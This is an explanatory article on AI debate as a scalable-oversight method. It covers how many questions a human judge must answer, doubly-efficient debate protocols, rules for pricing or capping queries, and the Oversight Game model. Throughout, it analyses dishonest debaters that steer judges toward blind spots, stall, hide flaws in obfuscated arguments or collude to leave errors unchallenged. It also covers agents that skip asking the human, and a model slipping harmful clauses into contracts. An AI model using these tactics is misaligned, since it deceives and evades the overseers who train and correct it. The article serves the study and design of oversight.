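# The cost of asking the human judge in AI debate, and how it shapes debate protocols

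## How AI debate works and why the judge's time is limited

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems answer the same question and argue, each trying to expose mistakes in the other's arguments, and a human judge decides who has won. Both systems then learn from the verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult to evaluate directly.

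Training on human opinion usually means showing people a system's outputs and rewarding the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Debate is for cases where they can't, but could if someone showed them where to look.

### The rules of the game

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The judge's instructions are in ordinary language; Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither benefits from letting the other's error pass. In the 2018 version, the debaters may choose the same answer. Later theoretical work usually fixes the roles, so that Alice makes a claim and Bob attacks it.

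Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. They never discuss the beaches, the summer temperatures in Alaska or the merits of Hawaii, because each debater responds only to the previous statement. The judge therefore reads just one line of an enormous tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. If both debaters choose their replies well, the result is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go learns something about which of them is stronger, even without being able to evaluate their moves.

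A developer would train the debaters by self-play, the technique behind the Go program AlphaZero. Copies of one model take both sides, and each verdict adjusts the model towards statements that win. Since the copies share their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the two sides are equally able. Training uses up the human verdicts. Afterwards, Irving and colleagues suggest, the system can state its answer without a debate.

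Debate depends on the central claim of *AI safety via debate*, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and its own test was small. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, announced rival labels, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge. The judge, an image classifier rather than a person, saw only those pixels. Given six pixels picked at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six, the correct label won on 88.9% of the images. Competition between debaters can therefore make a small amount of evidence more informative, at least when neither can lie about a pixel.

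### What a polynomial-time judge can settle

To study how far debate could reach in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm and used computational complexity theory, which studies how the time or memory a problem requires grows with its size. If n is the length of the question, big-O notation describes the rate of growth in n, ignoring constant factors. When n doubles, an O(n) procedure takes about twice as long and an O(n²) procedure about four times as long, while an O(log n) procedure needs only a fixed amount of extra work. An O(1) procedure never takes more than some fixed number of steps, however long the question is. That number could be one or ten thousand, and the difference matters when each step is a question to a person.

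An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Three classes of yes-or-no problems recur in the theory of debate:

- **P** contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, such as whether a given number is prime.
- **NP** contains the problems where a "yes" comes with a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Filling in a very large sudoku may take ages, but checking a completed grid is quick.
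- **PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is an example: a program can try one continuation after another and reuse the same memory, though the number of continuations is exponential (it grows like 2ⁿ).

Irving and colleagues matched these classes to kinds of supervision. A judge who answers the question alone can settle problems in P, and a judge who checks an answer that one AI system supplies can settle problems in NP. In a debate of two moves, Alice wins if she has a statement x that the judge will accept whatever Bob replies. This is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question, y is Bob's reply and H is the judge. Each further move adds another ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for all"). If the number of moves may grow polynomially with n, debate with perfect play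 can settle every problem in PSPACE with a judge who needs only polynomial time.

Their example of counting primes shows how debate lets a judge settle a question too large to check directly. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after a hundred rounds the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to do some adding and subtracting and check whether that number is prime.

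Alice has done far more work, because she needs exact counts. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps, which here is about a thousand trillion. Their model allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later objected to this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), because real systems may be unable to play the honest strategy if it can require exponential work.

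The judge in the 2018 model never makes a mistake and can do any polynomial amount of work. Polynomial time is a reasonable standard for what is feasible on a fast computer, but it puts no useful limit on human hours. For example, a judge whose work grows as n³ counts as efficient under the theorem. On a question a thousand words long, that judge would need a billion steps, which would take just under 32 years at one step a second without breaks.

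Irving and colleagues wrote that "human time is expensive" and proposed training a model to predict the human's verdicts and judge most debates. They also worried that a method which depends on human input might lose out to training in simulated environments, which produce examples faster. But their theorem covers what debate can decide, not how much of the judge's time a decision takes. Eight years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Debate is efficient with your time* that earlier work had still not analysed how much of a debate the judge has to look up.

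### Why one training example can be expensive

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) illustrates the demands on the human judge with a language model that drafts laws. Its example of the danger comes from Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the New York official who accumulated enormous power without ever holding elected office. Moses wrote legislation himself, and a few key phrases gave him more power than the legislators who sponsored and passed the bills realized.

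A model with the same legal skill could also slip a dangerous phrase into a contract, and a reader who skims the draft or samples a few pages would probably miss it. Expert lawyers would have to check the whole text before anyone could trust it, and their fee would buy feedback on only one training example. Debate would instead have a second system, equally good at law, find the phrase and show it to the lawyers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had used the same kind of case a year earlier, citing misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. They said they wanted to give feedback on an entire contract by showing a human a small number of sentences that doesn't grow with the contract's length.

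Human judges are slow as well as expensive. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that developers typically collect human labels offline in batches, rather than during training. This delays training, and the labels may describe the behaviour of an older version of the model by the time developers use them.

Giving the judge more time does not always help. *Writeup*, an OpenAI progress report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates held in the second half of 2019 with people in all the roles. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who did not. (An ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. Does the water level rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts?) The free-form debates were unreliable even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, because the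 dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak part of the argument. The team changed the format so that each round dealt with one narrow claim, and aimed for more than 90% correct verdicts with at most ten minutes for the judge to read and decide. This target limits the judge's time, which leaves the rules of the debate as the thing to improve.

### Separating the human from the procedure

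In the 2018 game, the judge both follows the debate and supplies human judgement. Later theory separates these two jobs, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from that separation. Brown-Cohen and Irving's example of a research task shows the difference. A researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students writes a plan to find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. Most of this is mechanical, but a person has to judge whether each study's flaws are "clear".

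The model represents the human judge as an **oracle**, which takes a yes-or-no question and returns the human's answer in one step. Theorists call this black-box access, because nobody in the model can see how the human reaches the answer. A **human query** is one question actually put to the judge, such as "Does this trial have a clear methodological flaw?" The number of queries is only a rough measure of the judge's effort, since a question answered at a glance and one that takes an expert a week of reading each count as one.

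The **transcript** is everything the debaters have written. Here it might contain Alice's list of studies, her claim about each, and Bob's objection to one of them. The **verifier** is the fixed procedure that reads parts of the transcript, sends questions to the human, and outputs the winner. It could be a short program that looks up the study Bob objected to and sends only that study to an expert.

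Debaters also consult the oracle, but they do it by predicting its answer. When Alice writes that an expert would find no flaw in a trial, she is relying on what she learned in training, which takes no human time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore count only the verifier's queries, and they count them only during training. Once the system is in use, the debate still takes place, but no human takes part, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

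A protocol, the full set of rules for a debate, has to satisfy two conditions. **Completeness** means that an honest defender of a true claim wins. If the caffeine analysis is right, no objection Bob invents should defeat it. **Soundness** means that the verifier rejects a false claim with a stated probability. If Alice has slipped in a worthless trial, an honest Bob should be able to expose it, even if Alice has far more computing power. When human answers vary from one occasion to the next, neither condition can hold with certainty, so the verifier must instead accept true claims more than half the time and false ones less than half the time, by a fixed margin. Running the debate repeatedly and taking the majority outcome widens the margin but requires asking the human more questions.

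If the researcher's plan takes T steps to carry out, checking it directly may take up to T human queries. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that, under suitable assumptions, a debate needs only a constant number of queries if the debaters can write out the whole computation. If they can't, a false argument may contain an error that neither debater can find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of this line of research as finding protocols that solve broad classes of problems with few queries to the human-judgement oracle.

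Even when the judge answers only a few queries, someone or something has to choose them well, and the theory offers several candidates. In the caffeine example, Bob picks the study the expert sees, under rules that somebody wrote in advance. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats the timing of human consultation as part of the full checking procedure, which would take too much work to run and which debate is supposed to shortcut. UK AISI's research agenda from the same year lists as an open problem how to design the process by which people rule on sub-claims during training. This leaves open how much human judgement a correct verdict needs and who decides when to use it.

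## What happens when asking the human is free

Some training signals are very easy to obtain. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Go, where a program can work out the winner from the final board, so a developer can score as many games as the computers can play. If human judgement were as easy to obtain, debate would need no rules about when to consult it, because a person could check every step of every argument. The post uses this situation as its standard and counts supervision as effective if it produces the same incentives as unlimited human judgement.

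In practice, human time is expensive for the developer, but a debater that can call on the human at will bears none of the expense. Suppose the rules let either debater put any disputed step to the human. An informal argument suggests what would happen:

1. The human's answer settles a disputed step.
2. On each disputed step, one debater expects the human to agree with it.
3. That debater improves its chance of winning by asking.
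4. Asking costs the debater nothing.
5. So every disputed step goes to the human.

If this is right, debate spares the human only the undisputed steps, and there may be few of those. A debater that expects to lose can dispute every step, because extra challenges don't make losing any worse for it.

Weak assumptions are enough to show that one debater gains from a free question unless it would leave their chances of winning unchanged. Let p be Alice's chance of winning if nobody asks the human about a step, and q her chance if somebody does, and suppose both debaters agree on these estimates. Asking changes Alice's chance by q − p and Bob's by p − q, so one of them gains whenever p and q differ. For example, suppose Alice relies on a trial with an odd control group. A judge who only reads the debate would side with her 70% of the time, while an expert who examined the trial would do so 40%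 of the time. Bob gains 30 percentage points by sending for the expert, even though he is far from certain what the expert will say.

### Where the argument can fail

In the oracle model, the human's answer settles a step by definition. Real people sometimes can't answer, and an extension of the model in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* lets the oracle return "I don't know" as well as yes or no. People can also be confidently wrong. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, sketches an analysis in which debaters exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy, but warns that they can amplify an error the jurors share, so asking more people may not fix the problem even when asking is free.

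A correct answer can also mislead the judge, leaving the dispute unresolved or wrongly decided. The post *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes judges who misunderstand a fact check and draw the wrong conclusion, and judges who trust a debater because of true but irrelevant statements. It attributes the misunderstandings mostly to the experiment's design, but argues that people are prone to both mistakes. For instance, a judge who learns that a quotation is genuine may believe the whole argument around it.

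Choosing when to ask the human also gives a debater power. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, illustrated this in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, using a story about Lyndon Johnson. As majority leader in the US Senate, Johnson could decide when to call a vote. He sat in the chamber while senators came and went, and called the vote when those present favoured his side. Irving calls this a badly designed game, in which nobody equally skilled was working against Johnson. A debater with free access to the human could similarly wait to ask until the discussion so far makes a false step look plausible.

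The argument also assumes that a debater knows which step to ask about. Irving recalls that in OpenAI's physics debates, people sometimes won with a complicated false argument whose flaw neither debater could find. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (2026), he describes the tactic as veering the debate into an area where everything is confusing. Free questions would help the honest debater. If the human can judge each step, the debater can ask about every step in turn until one fails, without knowing where the flaw is. But someone still has to do the work of checking the whole argument.

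Finally, a debater may already be winning. If Bob finds a misplaced comma in a contract and any reader can see its effect, p and q are almost equal, and he has no reason to call an expert. A good debate format is designed to produce this situation, so that the judge's verdict on the transcript matches what a full check would have found.

It is hard to tell from current experiments how often that happens. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution about an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which debaters quoted from stories the judge couldn't see, and the system verified the quotations. Honest debaters still won when the quotations weren't verified. Irving says perfect play can't explain this, because without verification there is no reason for honesty to win. He suggests the models were bad at inventing plausible lies, gave themselves away, or were inclined to tell the truth. If so, honest debaters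 may need verification more as their opponents improve.

### Putting a price on a question

The time a human judge spends depends on how many steps they check. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 10,000 training debates, each with a 1,000-step argument, and an expert needs five minutes to check a step. Checking one step per debate would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one person. Checking every step would take about 83 hours per debate, or more than 400 working years in total.

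A developer can make debaters take account of this by subtracting a penalty from their reward for each question they ask. If a debater receives +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and its chance of winning is p, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A question that raises p by d adds 2d to the expected reward, so it is worth asking only if 2d exceeds the penalty. In the example of the odd control group, d is 0.3, so Bob will ask if the penalty is below 0.6.

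The developer can base the penalty for asking a question on how much expert time a correct verdict is worth. Suppose the developer would spend 100 minutes of expert time to turn a wrong verdict into a right one. A five-minute question uses a twentieth of that. The debater's reward is 2 higher for winning than for losing, so the matching penalty is a twentieth of 2, or 0.1. With this penalty, a debater asks only if the answer will raise its chance of winning by more than five percentage points.

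This calculation assumes every change in the verdict is an improvement. But a dishonest debater who knows the expert will misjudge a step also gains by asking about it, and will accept the same penalty to do so. The penalty therefore reduces the number of questions but doesn't make debaters more honest in what they ask.

### Caps, prices and who pays

The effects of rationing depend on who can ask and whose allowance each question counts against. Comparing an honest debater with a stalling one helps show this. A stalling debater disputes steps it knows are sound to use up questions or wear down its opponent.

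The simplest rule is a fixed cap on questions. With ten questions per debate, the human spends at most 50 minutes. An honest Bob who knows which of Alice's steps is wrong needs only one question. But if the debaters share the allowance, a dishonest Alice can use all ten questions on steps that are obviously right, leaving Bob unable to have the wrong step checked. Separate allowances prevent this, although a stalling Bob can still waste 50 minutes by challenging a sound argument ten times.

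Under a cap, questions are still free until the allowance runs out, so debaters have little reason to save any. The cap also hurts an honest debater that knows an argument is wrong but can't say where. If one of the argument's 1,000 steps is bad, ten questions about randomly chosen steps have a 1% chance of finding it. For a 50% chance, Bob would need 500 questions, which would take nearly 42 hours.

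If the debater who asks the human loses 0.1 per question, stalling is no longer worthwhile, because asking about an obviously sound step gains nothing. An honest debater with a decisive objection still has good reason to ask, since turning certain defeat into certain victory gains 2, far more than the 0.1 lost.

Alice can escape a challenge if each of her errors is too small to justify a question. Suppose her argument contains ten errors, and exposing each one would raise Bob's chance of winning by four percentage points. Each question is worth 0.08 to Bob and costs 0.1, so he asks none of them. Exposing all ten errors would raise his chance by 40 points, which is worth 0.8 to him, but the questions would cost 1.

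A debater can also stall in a new way, by making its opponent ask the human. Suppose Bob disputes 30 sound steps, and the judge holds each dispute against Alice unless she has the human confirm the step. Defending all 30 costs her 3, so she ends with −2 even if she wins. She would do better to give up a true claim at the start and take −1. To avoid this, the rules must charge whoever raises the dispute, or let Alice ignore any dispute that Bob won't pay to test.

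Making the loser pay removes much of this problem. The loser is the debater whose position on the disputed step the human rejects. If the caller expects the human to agree with it with probability r, its expected payment is (1 − r) times the price. With r at 0.95 and a price of 0.1, the expected payment is 0.005, which is low enough for Bob to pursue even small errors. A stalling Bob pays the full 0.1 for nearly every bad challenge. A dishonest Alice who expects the human to reject a step does better to concede it than to defend it and pay, so many disputes would end before they reached the human.

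This rule has a weakness, because honest debaters have to pay when the human is wrong or when experts disagree. On a question of judgement, r might be only 0.6. If the developer has raised the price to 0.5 to discourage stalling, Bob's expected payment is 0.2, and he will drop any challenge that improves his chance of winning by less than ten percentage points. So a high price discourages honest challenges most on unclear questions, which are often the ones that need a human.

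Both rules for penalizing questions must also specify who, if anyone, receives the deducted reward. If no one does, the debate is no longer zero-sum. Each question slightly lowers the debaters' combined reward, so they have a shared interest in asking fewer. Two copies of the same model trained with such a penalty might learn to leave some errors unchallenged.

Paying the money to the opponent keeps the game zero-sum but creates a different incentive problem, because debaters can profit from questions that don't affect the verdict. Under the loser-pays rule, a caller that is 95% sure of the human's answer expects to make 0.09 on each question. Thirty such questions would earn about 2.7, more than the difference between winning and losing the debate. Alice would then profit from making true statements that look false, because each one might tempt Bob into a dispute he will lose.

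The last option is to bar the debaters from calling the human, as in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, where only the verifier can question a real person. Bob can point to a step, but a fixed procedure determines whether an expert sees it. In the simplest version, the verifier asks at most one question, at the end of the debate.

An honest Bob who knows where the error is points to it and wins. A Bob who stalls by pointing to a sound step loses after taking five minutes of the expert's time. The debaters' rewards include no penalty for asking, so the game stays zero-sum. This makes the verifier rule the easiest of the four to defend when an honest debater can locate the error. The rule is less helpful when neither debater can locate it, because Bob has only one chance to point. A developer must also decide in advance how many questions the verifier may ask, whereas a penalty for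 asking lets the number vary with the difficulty of the debate.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) presents a formal model in which asking a human has a cost, though it involves an AI agent doing a task rather than a debate. The agent is already trained and stays unchanged. At each step it proposes an action, and an added layer determines whether a human can correct that action.

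The two players, the AI and the human, choose simultaneously. The AI chooses whether to "play" (carry out the proposed action) or "ask", and the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can approve the action, replace it or shut the system down. Otherwise the action goes ahead. The human can't override an AI that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is too expensive or impossible, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask.

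In the main version of the game, both players receive the same reward. They lose a large amount λ whenever an unsafe action goes ahead, a small amount c_ask whenever the AI asks, and a small amount c_over whenever the human oversees. The AI therefore wastes c_ask if it asks when the human isn't overseeing, and the human wastes c_over by overseeing when the AI plays instead of asking.

Overman and Bayati prove that an AI that gains by asking less does not harm the human if two conditions hold. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that when either player alone changes strategy, its expected total reward changes by exactly as much as a shared function, Φ. The human's expected total reward is then Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the AI's strategy. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that this remainder does not fall when the AI switches from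 asking to playing, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

Suppose the AI switches from asking to playing in one situation and does at least as well as before. The AI's reward changes by the same amount as Φ, so Φ has not fallen. The change in the human's reward equals the change in Φ plus the change in the remainder. Neither of these is negative, so the human is no worse off.

When the players share one reward, both conditions hold automatically, but the theorem then adds very little, because anything that benefits the AI also benefits the human. An AI with somewhat different goals is a harder case. Overman and Bayati show that if each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ at each step, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI stops asking in one situation. The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a common choice,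 the possible loss is 400κ, so even a slight difference in goals weakens the guarantee considerably.

A further theorem about the amount of oversight assumes the shared reward and at least one pair of strategies that never lets an unsafe action through. Among these safe pairs, the one with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce the cost alone without giving up safety. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this pair. Overman and Bayati also show that if each correction lowers the agent's task performance by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ).

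The researchers first tested the idea in a small grid world. After an agent had learned an efficient route to a goal, they put lava at three places along it. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way, and corrected the agent by picking a random move that avoided the lava. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. For the next move alone, a joint intervention was worth its 0.2 penalty if it reduced the risk of lava by more than 0.4 percentage points. Both players began by intervening about half the time and ended at 28.2%, while the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero.

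In a second experiment, two fine-tuned versions of a language model with 30.5 billion parameters played the AI and the human. Overman and Bayati built 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which assistants use tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't say how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. After training, the AI asked the human in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw in 99.8% of risky situations and 2.7% of safe ones.

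These results show that two models can learn when a question is worth its cost, in scenarios where the risks are already specified. They are weaker evidence about real oversight. The scenarios guarantee a safe next step whenever the AI asks and the human oversees. No person took part, and the researchers chose the costs of asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real human overseers to future work.

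The game also differs from debate in the problem it addresses, which is when an agent should seek help. Overman and Bayati point out that the human is a player in their game but a passive judge in a debate.

The main theorem about the Oversight Game doesn't carry over to debate, because a debate is zero-sum. A two-player zero-sum game has a function like Φ only if the reward splits into two parts, each depending on only one player's strategy. The reward in a debate doesn't split this way, because the value of Alice's statement depends on how Bob replies. In the Oversight Game, the cost of asking gives both players a reason to avoid needless questions, which is what the designer wants. In a debate, two players who both want fewer questions may also leave each other's errors unchallenged.

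## Counting the questions put to the human

Debaters who both want fewer questions may go easy on each other, so a designer might prefer to limit the number of questions by rule instead of penalizing them for each question. Doubly-efficient debate, introduced in 2023, takes this approach. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, their slides listed the expense of human judgement as one of four problems with the 2018 theory. They concluded that a theory of debate needs tight bounds on the exact number of human queries.

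### Which calls count

The model starts with a program of T steps, which can be computer code or a set of instructions in ordinary language, such as the researcher's plan for reviewing the evidence on caffeine. Some steps call the human-judgement oracle. Alice claims that the program outputs "yes" on a given input, and Bob claims that it outputs "no".

The oracle can also stand for search results, sensor readings or anything else nobody can work out from the program alone. Classical methods for checking the work of a single powerful AI fail when a program can call such an oracle, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use two competing debaters. In the basic version of their model, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Judges whose answers vary need a protocol that uses more resources.

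Alice, Bob and the verifier can all call the oracle, but only the verifier's calls count as questions to the human, because the debaters predict the answers instead of asking. The debaters can use their predictions however they like, including by misreporting them. The verifier has to ask real people because the developer wants a system whose decisions people would agree with, and a debater's claim can't establish that they would.

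*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* also counts the queries each player makes, in a separate file. It is a version of the theory for judges whose answers vary, written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues later counted the bits of transcript that the judge reads instead.

"Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater's time may grow only polynomially with the length of the input, and that the verifier must be much faster. The number of human queries should ideally be constant. The dishonest debater has no limits.

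### Checking a single step

The protocol has three moves:

1. Alice writes out the whole run of the program, line by line. Wherever the program calls for a human answer, she writes her prediction of it. Her last line is the program's output.
2. Bob names one line that he claims is wrong, along with the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The verifier reads those lines and checks the disputed one. If it records a human answer, the verifier puts the question to the human. Otherwise the verifier carries out the step itself. Alice wins if the line is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

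The proof that the honest side wins has two cases. If the program ends with "yes", an honest Alice writes out the true run, so every line passes the check and she wins whichever line Bob names. If the program ends with "no", Alice must still write "yes" on the last line to avoid conceding, so her transcript differs from the true run somewhere. Bob runs the program himself and names the first line that differs. All the lines before it are correct, so the named line doesn't follow from them and Alice fails the check.

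Bob has to choose his line carefully, because the verifier checks each line only against the lines it depends on. If Alice includes a worthless trial but averages the results correctly, Bob has to point to the trial to win. He loses if he points to the average, even though it is wrong, because her arithmetic is right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the result for any yes-or-no problem that a program with access to the oracle can decide in T steps. If l is the length of a question to the oracle, the protocol always reaches the right verdict within these bounds:

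- The verifier makes O(1) human queries. In the protocol above, it makes at most one.
- The verifier's time is O(l log T). The factor of log T comes from the length of a line's address: ten binary digits can label about a thousand lines, and thirty can label about a billion.
- The honest debater's time is O(T log T), only slightly more than the T steps of running the program.

By comparison, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the number of human judgements in the 2018 protocol as polynomial in T.

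The low verifier time depends on cross-examination, which lets the verifier read only the lines that Bob selects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol without cross-examination, which uses the same halving trick as the debate about counting primes. Alice states what the program's memory contains halfway through the run, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this until one step remains. The verifier still needs at most one human answer, but it has to read about log T complete snapshots of the memory, which takes O(S log T) time for a program with S units of memory.

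Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two AI models having equal abilities and on one of them being truthful. The theorem allows Alice to be far stronger than Bob, provided that Bob can run the program and predict the human's answers. The objection about truthfulness is stronger. The proof shows that an honest strategy exists and wins, but a developer still has to train models that find it. If Alice writes a false step and Bob points to a different one that is sound, the verifier uses its one question on the sound step and declares Alice the winner.

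### A review of 400 studies

Suppose the search in the caffeine review finds 400 studies, and each needs three human judgements: whether it concerns caffeine and learning, whether it has a clear methodological flaw, and whether what it measured counts as final exam performance. Carrying out the plan directly requires the human to answer 1,200 questions. At ten minutes each, that is 200 hours of expert time, or five working weeks, for a single training label.

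In the debate, Alice predicts all 1,200 answers and quotes the passages that support them. She then runs the statistics and reports that caffeine improves learning. Bob goes through the same steps and challenges line 650 of her judgements, the second one on study 217. Alice wrote that this study has no clear methodological flaw, but nearly half of its control group dropped out before the exam. The verifier asks an expert whether the study has such a flaw. The expert says yes, so Bob wins after ten minutes of human time.

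If Bob had objected to Alice's arithmetic instead, the verifier could have redone it without asking the human. The debate therefore needs at most one human answer, even if the search found 40,000 studies and the debaters had to predict 120,000 answers.

One answer is enough because Alice claims that every line is right, so a single wrong line refutes her. Without Bob, a reviewer would have to find that line first.

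The bound applies to each debate, so the human's total work still grows with the number of training debates. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that reinforcement learning needs a fast, scalable judge, and uses a language model as the judge.

### Letting Alice propose the plan

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to cases where the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice, rather than the researcher, writes the plan. She also justifies each part of it. The program now checks that every part is clearly correct and then carries out the plan. Alice writes out the run of this longer program, and Bob can object to a bad justification as well as to a misjudged study. If the plan has 40 parts and each needs one judgement, the full program would take 1,240 human answers, but the verifier still needs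 at most one.

This version covers problems where people could check a proposed solution given enough time, even if they could never have found it themselves. It is the counterpart of NP with human judgement added. If no valid solution exists, any solution Alice proposes must fail the program's check, so any transcript that shows it passing contains a wrong line for Bob to find.

The number of human queries and the verifier's time stay the same. The theorem gives the honest debater's time as O(T), but its proof takes that time from the earlier theorem, where it is O(T log T). Neither figure includes the work of finding a solution, which may be the hardest part, because in the model an honest Alice already has one.

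Letting Alice choose the solution also gives her new ways to deceive. Only one run of the program is correct when the researcher fixes the plan, but when Alice writes it, she can look for a plan with a bad step that the human will wrongly approve. Suppose experts approve 1% of bad steps by mistake, and Alice can predict which ones. If she drafts 300 plans with one bad step each, and the experts' mistakes are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one will pass. Bob may see the flaw, but he gains nothing by pointing it out, because the verifier accepts the expert's answer.

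*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation has a similar effect when AI agents do research, leaving the kinds of mistake that human reviewers are most likely to miss. The theorem does not rule out such mistakes, because it defines the human's answer as correct. The slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters who exploit systematic human errors as a problem for future work.

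### When debaters mispredict the human

The proof assumes that an honest debater predicts the human perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems, and they leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

Even a low error rate is a problem for Alice, because she has to get every line right. If she predicts each of the 1,200 answers correctly with probability 99%, and her errors are independent, her chance of writing a flawless run is about six in a million. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is about 30%. For a 90% chance, she would need an error rate of at most about one in 11,000 predictions.

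Alice can lose the debate over a mistake that doesn't affect the result. For example, she might wrongly exclude a study too small to change the conclusion. If Bob points to that line, the verifier finds it wrong and rejects a true claim. The protocol for judges whose answers vary tolerates small errors in Alice's predictions, but it uses more human answers.

An honest Bob has a similar difficulty. Suppose a dishonest Alice falsifies one line and gets the rest right, while Bob's predictions are 99% accurate. He will probably disagree with her about the false line, but also about roughly twelve true ones. If he can't tell which of these thirteen objections is correct, he has about an 8% chance of choosing it. Knowing how confident to be in each prediction would improve his odds but wouldn't guarantee a win.

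Alice and Bob may also make the same mistake, since they are usually copies of one model. Suppose both wrongly expect experts to accept a certain kind of control group. Bob never objects to it, so no expert sees it and training doesn't correct the mistake. A developer could reduce this risk by having the verifier ask about one extra line, chosen at random, in each debate. If the mistake affects 12 of the 1,200 lines, these checks would find it about ten times in a thousand debates. Each debate would then need at most two human answers instead of one.

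The accounting rule also leaves out any human time a developer uses to train the debaters to predict human judgement. Suppose the developer first has to collect 5,000 expert answers about education trials. That adds half an answer per debate if there are 10,000 debates, but 100 answers per debate if there are only 50. A hundred is far more than the one answer the rule counts, though still far fewer than 1,200. Counting only the verifier's calls is therefore most accurate when the model can already predict human judgement from its original training, or when the developer uses the same extra training for many debates.

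### When a step is too hard to judge alone

In the formal protocol, Bob names a line and the lines it depends on, and the verifier puts the question to the human expert. Bob can't explain what is wrong, so he can't mislead the expert with a clever speech, but the expert also has to recognise the flaw without his help.

Some flaws are hard to recognise in isolation. A contract clause may look harmless until someone reads it alongside a definition two hundred pages earlier. If the disputed line says "this clause gives nobody unintended power", it may depend on the whole contract, and an expert would then have to read all of it to answer the verifier's single query. The verifier's time bound reflects this by growing with l, the length of the question, but the query count is still one.

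A designer can make the expert's task easier by splitting the question. For a contract with 300 clauses, the program could check every pair of clauses, which takes 44,850 short questions. The expert then reads only the two clauses in dispute. Catching dangers that arise only when three clauses combine would take about 4.5 million questions. Splitting moves work from the expert to the debaters, but it helps only if each danger is visible in some small part of the contract.

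If a step stays hard, the expert will sometimes get it wrong, and how much this matters depends on the program. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that holds if most published papers support it. If Alice counts 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single wrong answer reverses the conclusion. Chen and colleagues argue that a result this fragile means little. They suggest making programs more robust by rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

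Under the accounting rule, this kind of redundancy takes almost no human time. The program could call for five people's answers to each of the 1,200 questions, and the verifier would still need to check only one answer, though the debaters would have to predict 6,000.

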